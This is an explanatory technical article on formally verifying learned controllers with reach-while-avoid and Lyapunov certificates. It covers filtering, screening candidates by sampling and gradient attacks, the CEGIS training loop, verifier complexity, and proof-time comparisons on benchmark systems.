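# Composing and Filtering Certificates to Verify Learned Controllers

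## What is a control certificate, and why is one hard to verify for a learned controller?

A controller is a rule that maps the current state of a system, such as a spacecraft's position and velocity, to an action, such as engine thrust. Engineers used to derive such rules from the equations of motion. Many now train a neural network instead, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network based on the rewards its actions receive in simulation. These networks can perform very well, but nobody can confirm by inspecting a network's weights that it will never fail, and simulations test only the starting points somebody chose to run.

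A control certificate is a function, V, used alongside a controller to prove that the system behaves as desired, which simulation cannot do. V assigns a number to every state of the system and satisfies a few inequalities, from which the desired behaviour follows by a short argument. According to *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), before machine learning people designed such functions by hand or used numerical procedures that required too much computation for most systems. A later optimisation technique, sum-of-squares, works only where the equations are polynomials and scales poorly to many dimensions. Training V as a neural network removes the restriction to polynomials, but verifying it requires proving an inequality about a neural network at every one of infinitely many states,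 which takes a lot of computation.

Researchers have tried to make verification easier by fixing part of V in advance (filtering), by rejecting bad candidates with quick tests before the full proof (screening), and by dividing one large task among several smaller certificates (composition). *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) introduced filtering and composition for the kind of task defined next, and tested both on a simulated spacecraft.

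### The reach-while-avoid task

At each discrete time step, the controller π picks the action π(x) for the current state x, and the next state is x' = f(x, π(x)), where f is an exact model of the physics. Nothing is random, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. The designer specifies an initial set of states where the system may start, a goal set, and an unsafe set that overlaps neither. A controller solves the reach-while-avoid task if every trajectory from the initial set enters the goal set at some step and never enters the unsafe set.

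A finite simulation can show that a controller enters an unsafe state, and an engineer can record and replay that trajectory. But however long a simulation runs without reaching the goal, it can't show that the controller never will, because the trajectory might just be slow. Control theory has one classical tool for avoiding unsafe states and another for reaching a goal.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its resting point. Like stored energy, it is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and falls toward zero along every trajectory. Computer scientists use nearly the same device, called a ranking function, to prove that a program halts, as Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. A ranking function falls with each step of the program and has a least value.

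A barrier function shows that a system avoids its unsafe states. Its value is above some threshold on the unsafe states and at or below it on the initial states, and it never rises above the threshold as the system moves from an initial state. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) uses a continuous-time version in which the threshold is zero and the function must be decreasing wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory can pass upward through that level. A barrier function does not show that the system reaches a goal, and even a car that stays parked has one.

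A reach-while-avoid certificate does both jobs with a single V. In the discrete-time form of Mandal and colleagues it comes with three numbers, α, β and ε, where α is greater than β and ε is greater than zero, and it must satisfy three conditions:

- the initial condition: V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x;
- the decrease condition: V(x) − V(x') ≥ ε for every state x that lies outside the goal set and has V(x) ≤ β;
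- the unsafe condition: V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

The states with V at most β make up the safe region. Those with V strictly between β and α form a buffer. These buffer states are not unsafe, but no trajectory from the initial set enters them on its way to the goal.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Let m be the minimum of V over all states. (The argument needs V to have a lower bound, and any network computed in finite-precision arithmetic has one.) Take a starting state x₀ outside the goal with V(x₀) ≤ β. By the decrease condition, V(x₁) ≤ β − ε. If x₁ is still outside the goal, the condition applies again because V(x₁) is below β, so V(x₂) ≤ β − 2ε. In general, if the states x₀ to xₜ₋₁ all lie outside the goal, then V(xₜ) ≤ β − tε. Since V(xₜ) is at least m, this gives t ≤ (β − m)/ε, so the trajectory must enter the goal within that many steps.

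Avoidance follows from the same inequalities. Every state on the way, including the goal state at the end, has a value of at most β. Unsafe states have values of at least α, which is larger than β, so no state on the way is unsafe.

The fixed amount ε matters because a decrease at every step doesn't by itself guarantee that the state reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is |x| ≤ 0.5 and each step halves the distance from x to the edge of the goal. Then |x| falls at every step, but the state never reaches the goal.

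The bound on the number of steps can be extremely loose. In their spacecraft experiments, Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷, with V equal to −10 on the goal, which gives a bound of at least 110 million steps. In simulation, controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 59 steps on average. Such a proof establishes that the spacecraft arrives but gives almost no useful information about when.

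The certificate's guarantee also ends when the trajectory reaches the goal. The decrease condition exempts goal states, so a trajectory may enter the goal, leave it and then enter the unsafe set. Edwards and colleagues point this out for their continuous-time certificate, and the discrete-time one has the same gap. Mandal and colleagues define the task to require safety at all times. The certificate guarantees this only if the run ends on arrival at the goal, as it does when docking completes, or if a separate argument covers what happens afterward.

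### An example on a line

Let the state x be a position on a line, and let each step move it towards zero by 0.5, or by the whole remaining distance if that is less:

x' = x − sign(x)·min(|x|, 0.5)

The goal set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the initial set is |x| ≤ 4 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 5. Let V(x) = |x|, β = 4, α = 5 and ε = 0.5. All three conditions hold, because V is at most 4 on initial states and at least 5 on unsafe states, and each step outside the goal lowers |x| by exactly 0.5. Since the minimum of V is 0, the bound is (4 − 0)/0.5 = 8 steps. The slowest start, x = 4, reaches the goal in 7 steps. The bound is one step higher because it allows for V falling all the way to 0, while the goal begins at 0.5.

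If we change the controller so that it sends the state from inside the goal to x = 6, the same V still satisfies every condition, even though the system now becomes unsafe each time after it reaches the goal.

Both functions in the example are small neural networks built from ReLUs, the most common building block of such networks. A ReLU outputs max(0, z) for an input z. V uses two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the controller's action uses two more, as 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

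### What a verifier does

A few lines of algebra are enough to verify the example, but a trained network is too complex to check this way. Instead, a program called a neural network verifier does the check. It takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the input condition but produces an output that violates the output condition. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition.

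To check the decrease condition, the verifier has to analyze the controller, physics and certificate together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) writes the whole expression V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) as a single graph of elementary operations and computes a guaranteed lower bound for it over a box of states. If the bound is high enough, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half.

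How finely the region must be cut depends on how tight the bounds are. In the example, for x between 1 and 4, V(x) lies between 1 and 4 and V(x') between 0.5 and 3.5. From those ranges alone, the decrease could be as low as −2.5, although its true value is 0.5 everywhere. With boxes of width 0.1, the ranges guarantee a decrease of 0.4, and 70 boxes cover the part of the safe region outside the goal. An equally fine grid in four coordinates would need 70⁴ boxes, about 24 million. Li and colleagues' verifier gets tighter bounds by bounding each operation with linear functions of x, which keep track of how x' changes with x. Between 1 and 4, where everything is linear, this gives exactly 0.5 without any cutting. Trained networks bend in many places, and the linear bounds are looser there, so the region has to be cut again.

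A verifier is sound if it never approves a false claim, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. A guarantee requires soundness. Incompleteness does not undermine the guarantee, but it can create extra work. For example, the solver dReal, one of two that Edwards and colleagues use, never misses a real counterexample but sometimes returns a spurious one, so a valid certificate can fail its check. Even a complete verifier may not reach a decision in practice, because any real run has a time limit.

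The reason lies in the ReLUs. Each one is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once someone fixes which are on, the network is a linear function, and looking for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the search belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once guessed: guess the on-off pattern, then solve the linear program. The number of patterns, however, doubles with every ReLU, and the search is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases would yield one for every problem in NP. (Strictly, finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is the mirror-image problem, coNP-complete.)

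Verifying a neural network is hard because of the kinks in its activation functions. If every unit passes on its input unchanged, verification takes only a single linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). With ReLU units, the problem is already hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). For certificates, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proved that checking that a ReLU Lyapunov function is positive is coNP-complete, and so is checking that it decreases.

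In the docking study, the controller has two layers of 20 ReLUs and the certificate has two layers of 30. The decrease condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice, for a total of 160 ReLUs and about 10⁴⁸ on/off patterns. A good verifier rules out nearly all of them in bulk, because most are impossible and bounds fix many units as on or off at once. Worst-case theory is therefore a poor guide to typical running times, but it does explain why nobody can guarantee that a given query will finish in a reasonable time.

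### Why not check the whole trajectory directly?

A verifier can check without a certificate whether the system can reach an unsafe state within k steps. This requires copying the controller k times, feeding each copy's result into the next, and running the verifier on the whole chain. The copying is called unrolling, and the method built on it is bounded model checking. In the example, seven steps need seven copies of the controller, with 14 ReLUs and 16,384 patterns, while the decrease condition needs six ReLUs and 64 patterns. Fifty steps of the docking controller would need 2,000 ReLUs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) warn in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that unrolling can make the running time grow exponentially. Checking k steps also doesn't rule out an unsafe state at step k + 1.

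One way to reduce this difficulty is to reuse work between steps, which let *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) trace a pendulum controller to a failure at step 51 in about half an hour. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) instead bounds the states reachable after a few steps and restarts from those bounds, so the verifier never handles a long chain of steps. However, the bounds also include unreachable states, and this excess can grow with each restart.

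A third method, k-induction, can cover trajectories of any length. It proves that a property holds for the first k steps, then proves that whenever the property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper from the docking group, tried this method. With the original controller, which had two layers of 256 units, verification was slow and found counterexamples in many regions at every k tried. After the controller was retrained to fly more directly, the checks succeeded with k between 1 and 12, but the proved property did not by itself establish that the spacecraft arrives.

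A theoretical result suggests that the number of steps is the main obstacle. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network only four units wide that is applied repeatedly to its own output, and asks whether any starting point in one given region ever reaches another. If the number of steps is limited and the limit is written in unary, with one mark per step, the question is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where 21 digits can represent more than a million steps, the question is complete for NEXP, a far harder class. If there is no limit, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Making the network narrower does not make the question easier.

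A certificate avoids the chain. The decrease condition covers a single step, with one copy of the controller and two of V, however long the trajectory is. But it must hold at every non-goal state of the safe region, including states that no trajectory visits. Someone also has to find V, and the undecidability remains in that search, which may fail.

If the controller succeeds within some fixed number of steps, a certificate always exists in principle. One example is the function V that equals the number of steps left before the goal, or a large constant wherever the trajectory becomes unsafe or never reaches the goal. But V jumps from one whole number to the next along boundaries that may be very intricate, and a small continuous network may be unable to represent V or any other valid certificate well.

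### The counterexample-guided loop

The usual way to search for V is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which alternates between training and verification. Mandal and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Train a first controller by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Sample states and compute a penalty wherever a condition fails. For the decrease condition the penalty at a sampled state x is max(0, δ + ε + V(x') − V(x)), where δ is a small safety margin. Adjust V and π together until the total penalty, the training loss, is zero.
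3. Ask the verifier whether the conditions hold at every state, sampled or not.
4. If it returns a counterexample, sample more states close by, add them to the training data and go back to step 2, now with smaller adjustments.
5. Stop when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out (12 hours in their experiments).

Step 4 includes extra sampling because one new point among thousands changes little. Edwards and colleagues also scatter points around the counterexample, and they follow the slope of the violated condition to where the violation is worst. Yarbrough and colleagues cut the state space into the regions on which the network is linear and can collect a counterexample from each region that fails.

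The guarantee depends only on step 3. If the verifier is sound, careless training can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. However, the loop is not complete, so it may run forever, and a run that finds no certificate does not show whether the controller is safe.

Zero loss in step 2 is not a proof because training checks only finitely many of the infinitely many states. In the example, suppose the training data are all multiples of 0.1, and the network has learned |x| plus a spike of height 1 at x = 2.05 that reaches only from 2.01 to 2.09. Three extra ReLUs can make such a spike. The conditions hold at every sample, and the loss, taken without a margin, is zero. But a step from 2.55 to 2.05 raises V from 2.55 to 3.05. Similar failures occurred when Mandal and colleagues trained single filtered certificates for the spacecraft on their smallest starting region. All five runs succeeded,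 but they took between 2 and 10 rounds, 5.6 on average, and every round but the last produced a candidate with zero loss that turned out to be wrong.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The first difficulty is dimension, the number of state variables. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) showed that the computation needed to verify a shallow network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the dimension, stays fixed. Yarbrough and colleagues quote an estimate that the number of linear regions in a random network grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the dimension. But dimension alone doesn't determine how long verification takes. Their own method took 77 seconds on a ten-dimensional epidemic model without a neural controller, and 3,194 seconds on a four-dimensional robot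 arm whose controller had four layers of 64 units.

Network size also matters. Two of the networks that Yarbrough and colleagues cut into linear regions had eight inputs each. The one with two layers of 64 units had 734 regions in the domain they examined, while the one with two layers of 256 had 6.4 million. The two networks were trained for different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of width, but it shows why Mandal and colleagues looked for the smallest networks with which their loop would still converge.

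A larger region of states is harder to certify because the verifier has to check more of the state space and V has to meet the certificate's conditions throughout it. When Yarbrough and colleagues stretched the domain of one two-dimensional system tenfold along one axis, they used a certificate network with twice as many units per layer, and the time rose from 8 to 19 seconds. Two other tools that had succeeded on the smaller domain exceeded the one-hour limit on the larger one.

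Training the controller and the certificate together adds another difficulty because the decrease condition depends on both networks, and changing either to fix a violation in one place can cause one elsewhere. Edwards and colleagues found that the certificate's penalties did not guide the controller strongly enough. They added a term that rewards motion towards the origin, and the success rate over 60 runs rose from 80 to 97 per cent. Because the decrease condition applies only where V is at most β, training can also reduce its penalty by pushing V above β nearly everywhere, which makes the initial condition harder to satisfy. The initial and unsafe conditions also require opposite changes to the same weights, often for states that are close together. In the docking experiments, the unsafe set begins one metre beyond the edge of the starting region.

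## How does filtering a certificate shorten the proof?

A network needs many training examples to learn that V should be high on unsafe states, but a few comparisons on position and velocity are enough to tell whether a given state is unsafe. Mandal and colleagues use such comparisons to fix part of the certificate in advance. They choose constants c₁ and c₂ with c₁ ≤ β < α ≤ c₂ and define V by cases:

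- V(x) = c₁ if x is in the goal set;
- V(x) = c₂ if x is in the unsafe set;
- V(x) = N(x), the output of a neural network N, everywhere else.

In code, this is a short wrapper that runs the two tests on the state and calls the network only when both fail. Mandal and colleagues call the tests filters and the result a filtered certificate. For the spacecraft, they set c₁ = −10, c₂ = 1.2, β = 1 and α = 1.00001.

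The filter in a filtered certificate only sorts states; it never changes an action or rejects a network. "Filter" has other meanings in this field. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes a safety filter, which monitors the actions a controller proposes and overrides those that could make a later failure unavoidable. Filtering can also mean discarding bad candidate certificates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) does this by testing each candidate on sampled states, and calls the step screening.

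### What the verifier still has to prove

The verifier can skip the unsafe condition, which now holds whatever the network's weights are, because V equals c₂ on every unsafe state and c₂ is at least α. For the initial condition, the verifier still checks that N(x) ≤ β for every initial state. This is slightly more than necessary, since V already equals c₁ on any initial state inside the goal set.

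The decrease condition needs more care. The verifier analyzes N, and N's output means nothing inside the goal and unsafe sets. Mandal and colleagues therefore check a different statement. For every state x outside both sets with N(x) ≤ β, the next state x' must satisfy

x' is not unsafe, and (x' is in the goal or N(x) − N(x') ≥ ε).

Unsafe starting states need no check because V is above β there. Requiring that x' is not unsafe adds nothing to the original condition, which already ruled out steps that raise V from at most β to c₂. The verifier has to check this requirement explicitly because N might be low at an unsafe x'. Exempting steps into the goal does weaken the condition, because N may be below c₁ somewhere outside the goal, and the new condition allows a step from there into the goal even though it raises V.

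The earlier proof of success still works. A starting state outside the goal with V at most β is not unsafe, because V equals c₂ on unsafe states, which exceeds β. The new condition therefore applies to it. Each step then either enters the goal or lowers N by at least ε, and no step enters the unsafe set. If m is a lower bound on N outside the goal and unsafe sets, the trajectory can stay outside the goal for at most (β − m)/ε steps and enters it at most one step later.

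The constant c₁ does not appear in this bound, so the filtered proof's bound can be lower than the spacecraft's 110 million steps, which came from setting V to −10 on the goal. If N stays above zero outside the goal, the bound is about 10 million steps.

In the docking study, filtering skips the check of the unsafe condition, which involves one copy of the certificate network, with 60 ReLUs. It leaves the larger query, the decrease condition, which involves 160. The skipped query is also awkward because the unsafe set is unbounded. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* describes a workaround for unfiltered certificates, which is to check the unsafe condition on a bounded part of the set and then check separately that the system can't reach any state beyond it. Filtering avoids both checks, but it adds a test that x' is not unsafe. That test involves the controller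 and one copy of the certificate network, or 100 ReLUs if the verifier runs it as a separate query. Filtering therefore shortens verification only modestly, and much of its benefit probably comes from training.

### Why training becomes easier

An unfiltered certificate needs a training penalty for each of its three conditions. Mandal and colleagues train a filtered one with two:

- the initial penalty, c_s times the average of max(0, δ₁ + V(x) − β) over sampled initial states;
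- the decrease penalty, c_d times the average of max(0, δ₂ + ε + V(x') − V(x)) over sampled states that lie outside the goal and unsafe sets and have V(x) ≤ β.

The training loss is their sum. The decrease condition is much harder to satisfy, so its weight c_d is 10, while c_s is 1. The margins δ₁ = 9 × 10⁻⁵ and δ₂ = 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁷ make the training conditions stricter than the proof requires, which leaves some room for error between samples. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the training target is a decrease of 10⁻⁴ per step, a thousand times what the verifier has to prove.

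Without the unsafe penalty, the network no longer has to rise steeply at the edge of the unsafe set. A steep rise would use some of the few bends that a small network has. Training also needs no samples from inside the unsafe set.

Fixing the goal values helps training. A network with random initial weights may assign some goal states values above β. A controller that correctly steps from the safe region into the goal would then incur a penalty, and training might change the controller to avoid that penalty. With V fixed at −10 on the goal, such a step incurs no penalty unless N(x) is close to −10 or lower. The proof does not require the decrease condition for these steps, so the size of c₁ matters only in training.

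Hard-coded values also have a drawback, because training adjusts the controller by following the slope of V at the next state, and a constant has no slope. When a sampled step ends deep in the unsafe set, V(x') stays at 1.2 if the controller's action changes slightly, so the decrease penalty can raise N(x) but can't steer the controller away. Steps that end just outside the unsafe set still provide a slope. In the docking experiments, the advantages of filtering outweighed this drawback. On the smallest starting region, all five filtered runs produced a proof, compared with one of five unfiltered runs.

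The same method would not work on the initial set. If V were constant there, any step that began and ended at initial states outside the goal would violate the decrease condition. The step from 3 to 2.5 in the previous section's line example is one such step.

### The example on a line, filtered

That example has the goal |x| ≤ 0.5, the initial set |x| ≤ 4 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 5, with steps of up to 0.5 towards zero, β = 4, α = 5 and ε = 0.5. Suppose training samples unsafe states only up to |x| = 7 and produces the network

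N(x) = |x| − 2·max(0, |x| − 6).

This equals |x| up to 6 and then falls. Every sampled unsafe state has a value of at least 5, so the unsafe penalty is zero. But N is not a certificate without a filter. At x = 9 the network outputs 3, which would place an unsafe state in the safe region. The decrease condition also fails at x = 9, because the value rises to 3.5 at the next state, 8.5.

With c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 6, the filtered certificate has V(9) = 6, and the network's error beyond 6 no longer matters. The verifier has to check the new decrease condition only for |x| between 0.5 and 4. From |x| ≤ 1 the next state is in the goal, and from everywhere else N falls by exactly 0.5. No step ends in the unsafe set, so the proof succeeds without retraining. It also lowers the bound on the number of steps from eight to seven, because N is above 0.5 outside the goal, so a trajectory can still be outside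 after six steps but not after seven. The slowest start needs all seven.

### What filtering needs and what it leaves

The verifier has to reason about the goal and unsafe sets, so simple formulas must describe them, and the verifier in the docking study needs those formulas to be piecewise linear. The original docking task's formulas were not. Its goal is a circle of radius 0.5 metres, which Mandal and colleagues replaced with a square of side 0.7 metres that fits inside it. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, where speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. They replaced each square root with the largest of a set of linear expressions, one for each direction. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* reports using 400 directions, which makes the approximation accurate to about 0.003 per cent.

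Both replacements make the task slightly harder, by shrinking the goal and enlarging the unsafe set, so a proof for the new task also covers the original. This method would not apply if the unsafe set had no such description, for instance if it consisted of all states in which a camera would show an obstacle.

Filtering also leaves most of the decrease condition in place. The goal square covers about 3 per cent of the safe positions on the smallest docking task, and about 0.3 per cent on the task with starting positions up to 5 metres. The network must still satisfy the condition everywhere else in the safe region. If N had the narrow spike at x = 2.05 described in the previous section, the filter would not hide it, so the verifier would still have to find it.

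A filtered certificate is usually discontinuous at the boundaries of the goal and unsafe sets. This is harmless in discrete time because the proof compares V only at successive states. Continuous-time certificates typically need V to be differentiable, so this construction doesn't directly apply to them.

### Building conditions into the network

Lyapunov functions have a condition that a network's form can guarantee smoothly: V must be zero at the equilibrium x\* and positive elsewhere. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

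V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + ‖(ηI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a trained matrix, I is the identity matrix and η is a small positive number. Both terms are zero at x\*. The second is positive everywhere else, because the matrix ηI + RᵀR never sends a nonzero vector to zero. They treat the controller similarly: they subtract the network's output at x\*, add the action u\* that holds the system there, and clip the result to the actuator's limits. The controller then outputs exactly u\* at the equilibrium, whatever its weights.

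The verifier still has to prove that V decreases, which is difficult near x\* because the required decrease shrinks to zero along with V. Yang and colleagues changed their verifier to favour splitting the region at x\*, where it needs tighter bounds. A reach-while-avoid certificate does not have this problem, since its goal is a region and the decrease condition only has to hold outside that region.

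Several later papers use similar constructions. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) extends them to systems whose equations depend on a varying parameter, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that guaranteed positivity makes training easier and faster. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of systems, restricting a network's form in this way still allows valid certificates. Networks with a fixed value at the equilibrium and positive values elsewhere can approximate a Lyapunov function that covers the whole region of attraction (the set of states from which the system converges) while keeping the strict decrease.

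A more general tool is a final layer that moves the network's output to a permitted value. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes one such design, HardNet, which enforces linear constraints on the output at each input and can still approximate any function that meets them. The initial and unsafe conditions are constraints of this kind, since each limits V at one state. The decrease condition compares V at two states, so correcting V at one state may break the condition for a step that starts or ends there.

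For some systems, a network's form can simplify even the condition on steps. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. It builds barrier functions from networks that are also monotone. Over a box of states, such a function is lowest at the bottom corner and highest at the top one. In the simplest version, if V is at most the threshold at the bottom corner, it is enough to check that V is also at most the threshold after a step from the top corner. Checking two corners per box then covers every state in the box, and zero training loss is a proof. The method certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds on average.

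This result covers safety but not reaching a goal, and it requires that any state larger than an unsafe state also be unsafe. The docking equations are not monotone, because velocity in the x direction reduces acceleration in the y direction. Alavi and colleagues point out that a larger monotone system can represent a system like this one, but their experiments use systems that are already monotone.

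### Making zero loss a proof

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gets its guarantee from the training loss and puts almost no restrictions on the network's form. It covers systems with continuous random disturbances, for which a certificate proves a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely. The certificate V must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on initial states, and large on unsafe states, and its expected rate of change must be negative outside the goal and the unsafe states. If V is at least 20 on the unsafe states, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent.

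The training program divides the state space into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on V and its expected rate of change over each cell. The loss adds up the worst violations these bounds allow, so zero loss means that the conditions hold at every state, not only at sampled ones. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. A network that reaches zero loss needs no separate verifier, but there is no guarantee if the loss stays above zero. A filtered certificate, by comparison, satisfies the unsafe condition before training begins.

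The number of cells limits the method. On one family of test systems with a 95 per cent target, training took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 640 in three, 4,241 in four and 114,282, or almost 32 hours, in five. An earlier method that trains on samples and verifies afterwards took 129 seconds on a two-dimensional pendulum, compared with 423 for this method, but ran out of memory in three dimensions. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems of two or three dimensions. The hardest, a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, took almost 23 hours.

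A variant for higher dimensions samples states and optimizes only the network's last layer. With a million samples, it handled ten dimensions in 94 seconds. The conditions then hold, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, outside a set that contains at most 0.013 per cent of the sampling distribution. Guarantees such as the 95 per cent one require the conditions to hold inside that set too, which the method does not establish.

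## How are candidates that will fail rejected before the full proof?

A certificate's conditions must hold at every state in a region, so one state that violates a condition is enough to reject a candidate. Checking a single state takes little computation, because a computer only has to run the controller, the physics and the certificate there. Screening uses these checks to search for a violating state before the full proof, so that no proof is attempted for candidates already shown to fail. A candidate still needs the proof if the search finds no violation.

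A violated condition rules out the certificate but not the controller, since another certificate might prove that the controller works. A simulated trajectory from the initial set into the unsafe set rules out both, because a controller that fails has no valid certificate.

An apparent violation may be only a rounding error. The docking certificates must fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step from values near 1, where single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart. A screen for such certificates should recompute a narrow violation in higher precision before rejecting the candidate. LLM2Cert, built by Cao and colleagues, rejects a candidate at this stage only after a separate check confirms the violation.

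### When a screen saves time

Suppose a full proof attempt costs v and a screen costs s. A share q of all candidates is bad, and the screen catches a share r of the bad ones. Every candidate goes through the screen, but only a share 1 − qr goes on to the proof, so screening changes the mean cost per candidate from v to

s + (1 − qr)v.

Screening saves time whenever s is less than qrv. As an invented example, suppose the full proof takes v = 3,600 seconds, the screen takes s = 10 seconds, a fraction q = 0.9 of candidates are invalid, and the screen rejects a fraction r = 0.8 of those. The mean time per candidate falls from 3,600 seconds to 10 + 0.28 × 3,600 = 1,018 seconds. Finding a valid candidate takes ten tries on average, so the expected total falls from ten hours to just under three. Even a screen that took no time and rejected every invalid candidate would leave a mean of 360 seconds,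 because valid candidates still need the proof.

The formula assumes that failed proofs take as long as successful ones. They often take less time, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds. If a failed attempt takes only time u, the screen saves qru − s per candidate. With u = 60 seconds, the saving is 33 seconds instead of 2,582.

Many candidates can be bad even after careful training. In Mandal and colleagues' five runs on the smallest starting region, 23 of 28 candidates were bad.

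When two screens are available, the first to run should be the one with the lower ratio of computation time to the share of all candidates it rejects. This is usually the faster screen, but it can be a slightly slower one that rejects far more candidates.

### Samples, trajectories and gradient attacks

The screen that takes the least compute is checking the training loss on fresh random samples. In the line example from the first section, V is |x| with a narrow spike at 2.05, and the decrease condition fails for starting states between 2.51 and 2.59. That interval is 0.08 units long, and the safe region outside the goal is 7 units long. A hundred random samples miss the interval about a third of the time, and a thousand almost never do. But if a flaw took up the same share of each of four coordinates, only one sample in 59 million would hit it.

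Simulating trajectories takes more computation, since each starting state requires many steps. It shows whether the system enters the unsafe set and whether V rises at any step. It works in any number of dimensions, but it misses violations at states the simulated trajectories don't visit.

A gradient attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for violations. It starts from many random states and moves each one a step in the direction that increases the violation fastest. If a step takes a state outside the region under test, the attack moves it back to the region's edge. The attack repeats this process for a fixed number of steps.

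The gradient attack works best when a flaw has sloping sides. Suppose the line example requires a decrease of only 0.1, and V has a triangular bump at 2.05 that is 0.4 wide and 0.42 high. A step onto the bump lowers V by 0.5 minus the bump's height at the landing point, so the condition fails only where the bump is higher than 0.4. A random sample finds the violation only if it lands in the 0.019-wide stretch of states that step there. A gradient attack can start anywhere in the 0.4-wide stretch that leads onto the bump and climb to the violation, so each start is 21 times as likely to succeed as a random sample. The attack is no better than random sampling against the narrow spike, because V falls by exactly 0.5 from states just outside the failing stretch, which leaves no slope to follow.

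### Training with attacks and proving once

Earlier methods for training neural Lyapunov functions ran a slow solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with gradient attacks, which run in large batches on graphics processors. They run the verifier only after training ends.

The final proofs took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for a vehicle following a path, and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane (six state variables). Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that receive only sensor readings and must estimate the state. Those proofs took 94 seconds for a pendulum and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with a distance sensor. Proofs this long would be impractical to attempt in every training round.

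The attacks also exposed a fault in the older formulation, which required V to decrease throughout a fixed box of states. On both quadrotor tasks, attacks kept finding counterexamples under that requirement, so no candidate was worth sending to the verifier. Yang and colleagues then required V to decrease only where it is below a threshold, and training reached a point where attacks found no counterexamples.

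Surviving an attack is weaker evidence when the candidate was trained against that attack. Training removes the flaws that the attack finds, so any that remain are mostly ones it tends to miss. This makes r in the cost formula lower than it would be for candidates that weren't trained against the attack. A screen before the proof should therefore use more starting points and more steps than the attack in training.

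### Three checks in order of cost

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) put every trained model through simulated trajectories, then a strong gradient attack, then a full proof. Their systems run in continuous time, so V must have a negative rate of change rather than fall at each discrete step. V need not be exactly zero at the resting point, and small violations near it are unavoidable, so they required V to fall only in the band of states where it lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂. If V falls throughout this band and no trajectory can leave the surrounding box, every trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ enters the inner set, where V is at most c₁, and stays there.

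The strongest check the models passed depended on the number of state variables. The table compares proof times for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues extended for this work, and dReal, an older general-purpose solver.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed for the full condition | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof | 3.94 s | 39,265 s |
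| Double integrator | 2 | Proof | 3.00 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | Proof | 3.64 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 2 | Proof | 3.94 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | Proof | 3.77 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | Proof | 3.67 s | 142 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Proof | 76,443 s | No result |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Gradient attack | 209,504 s (weaker property) | – |
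| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | Gradient attack | – | – |
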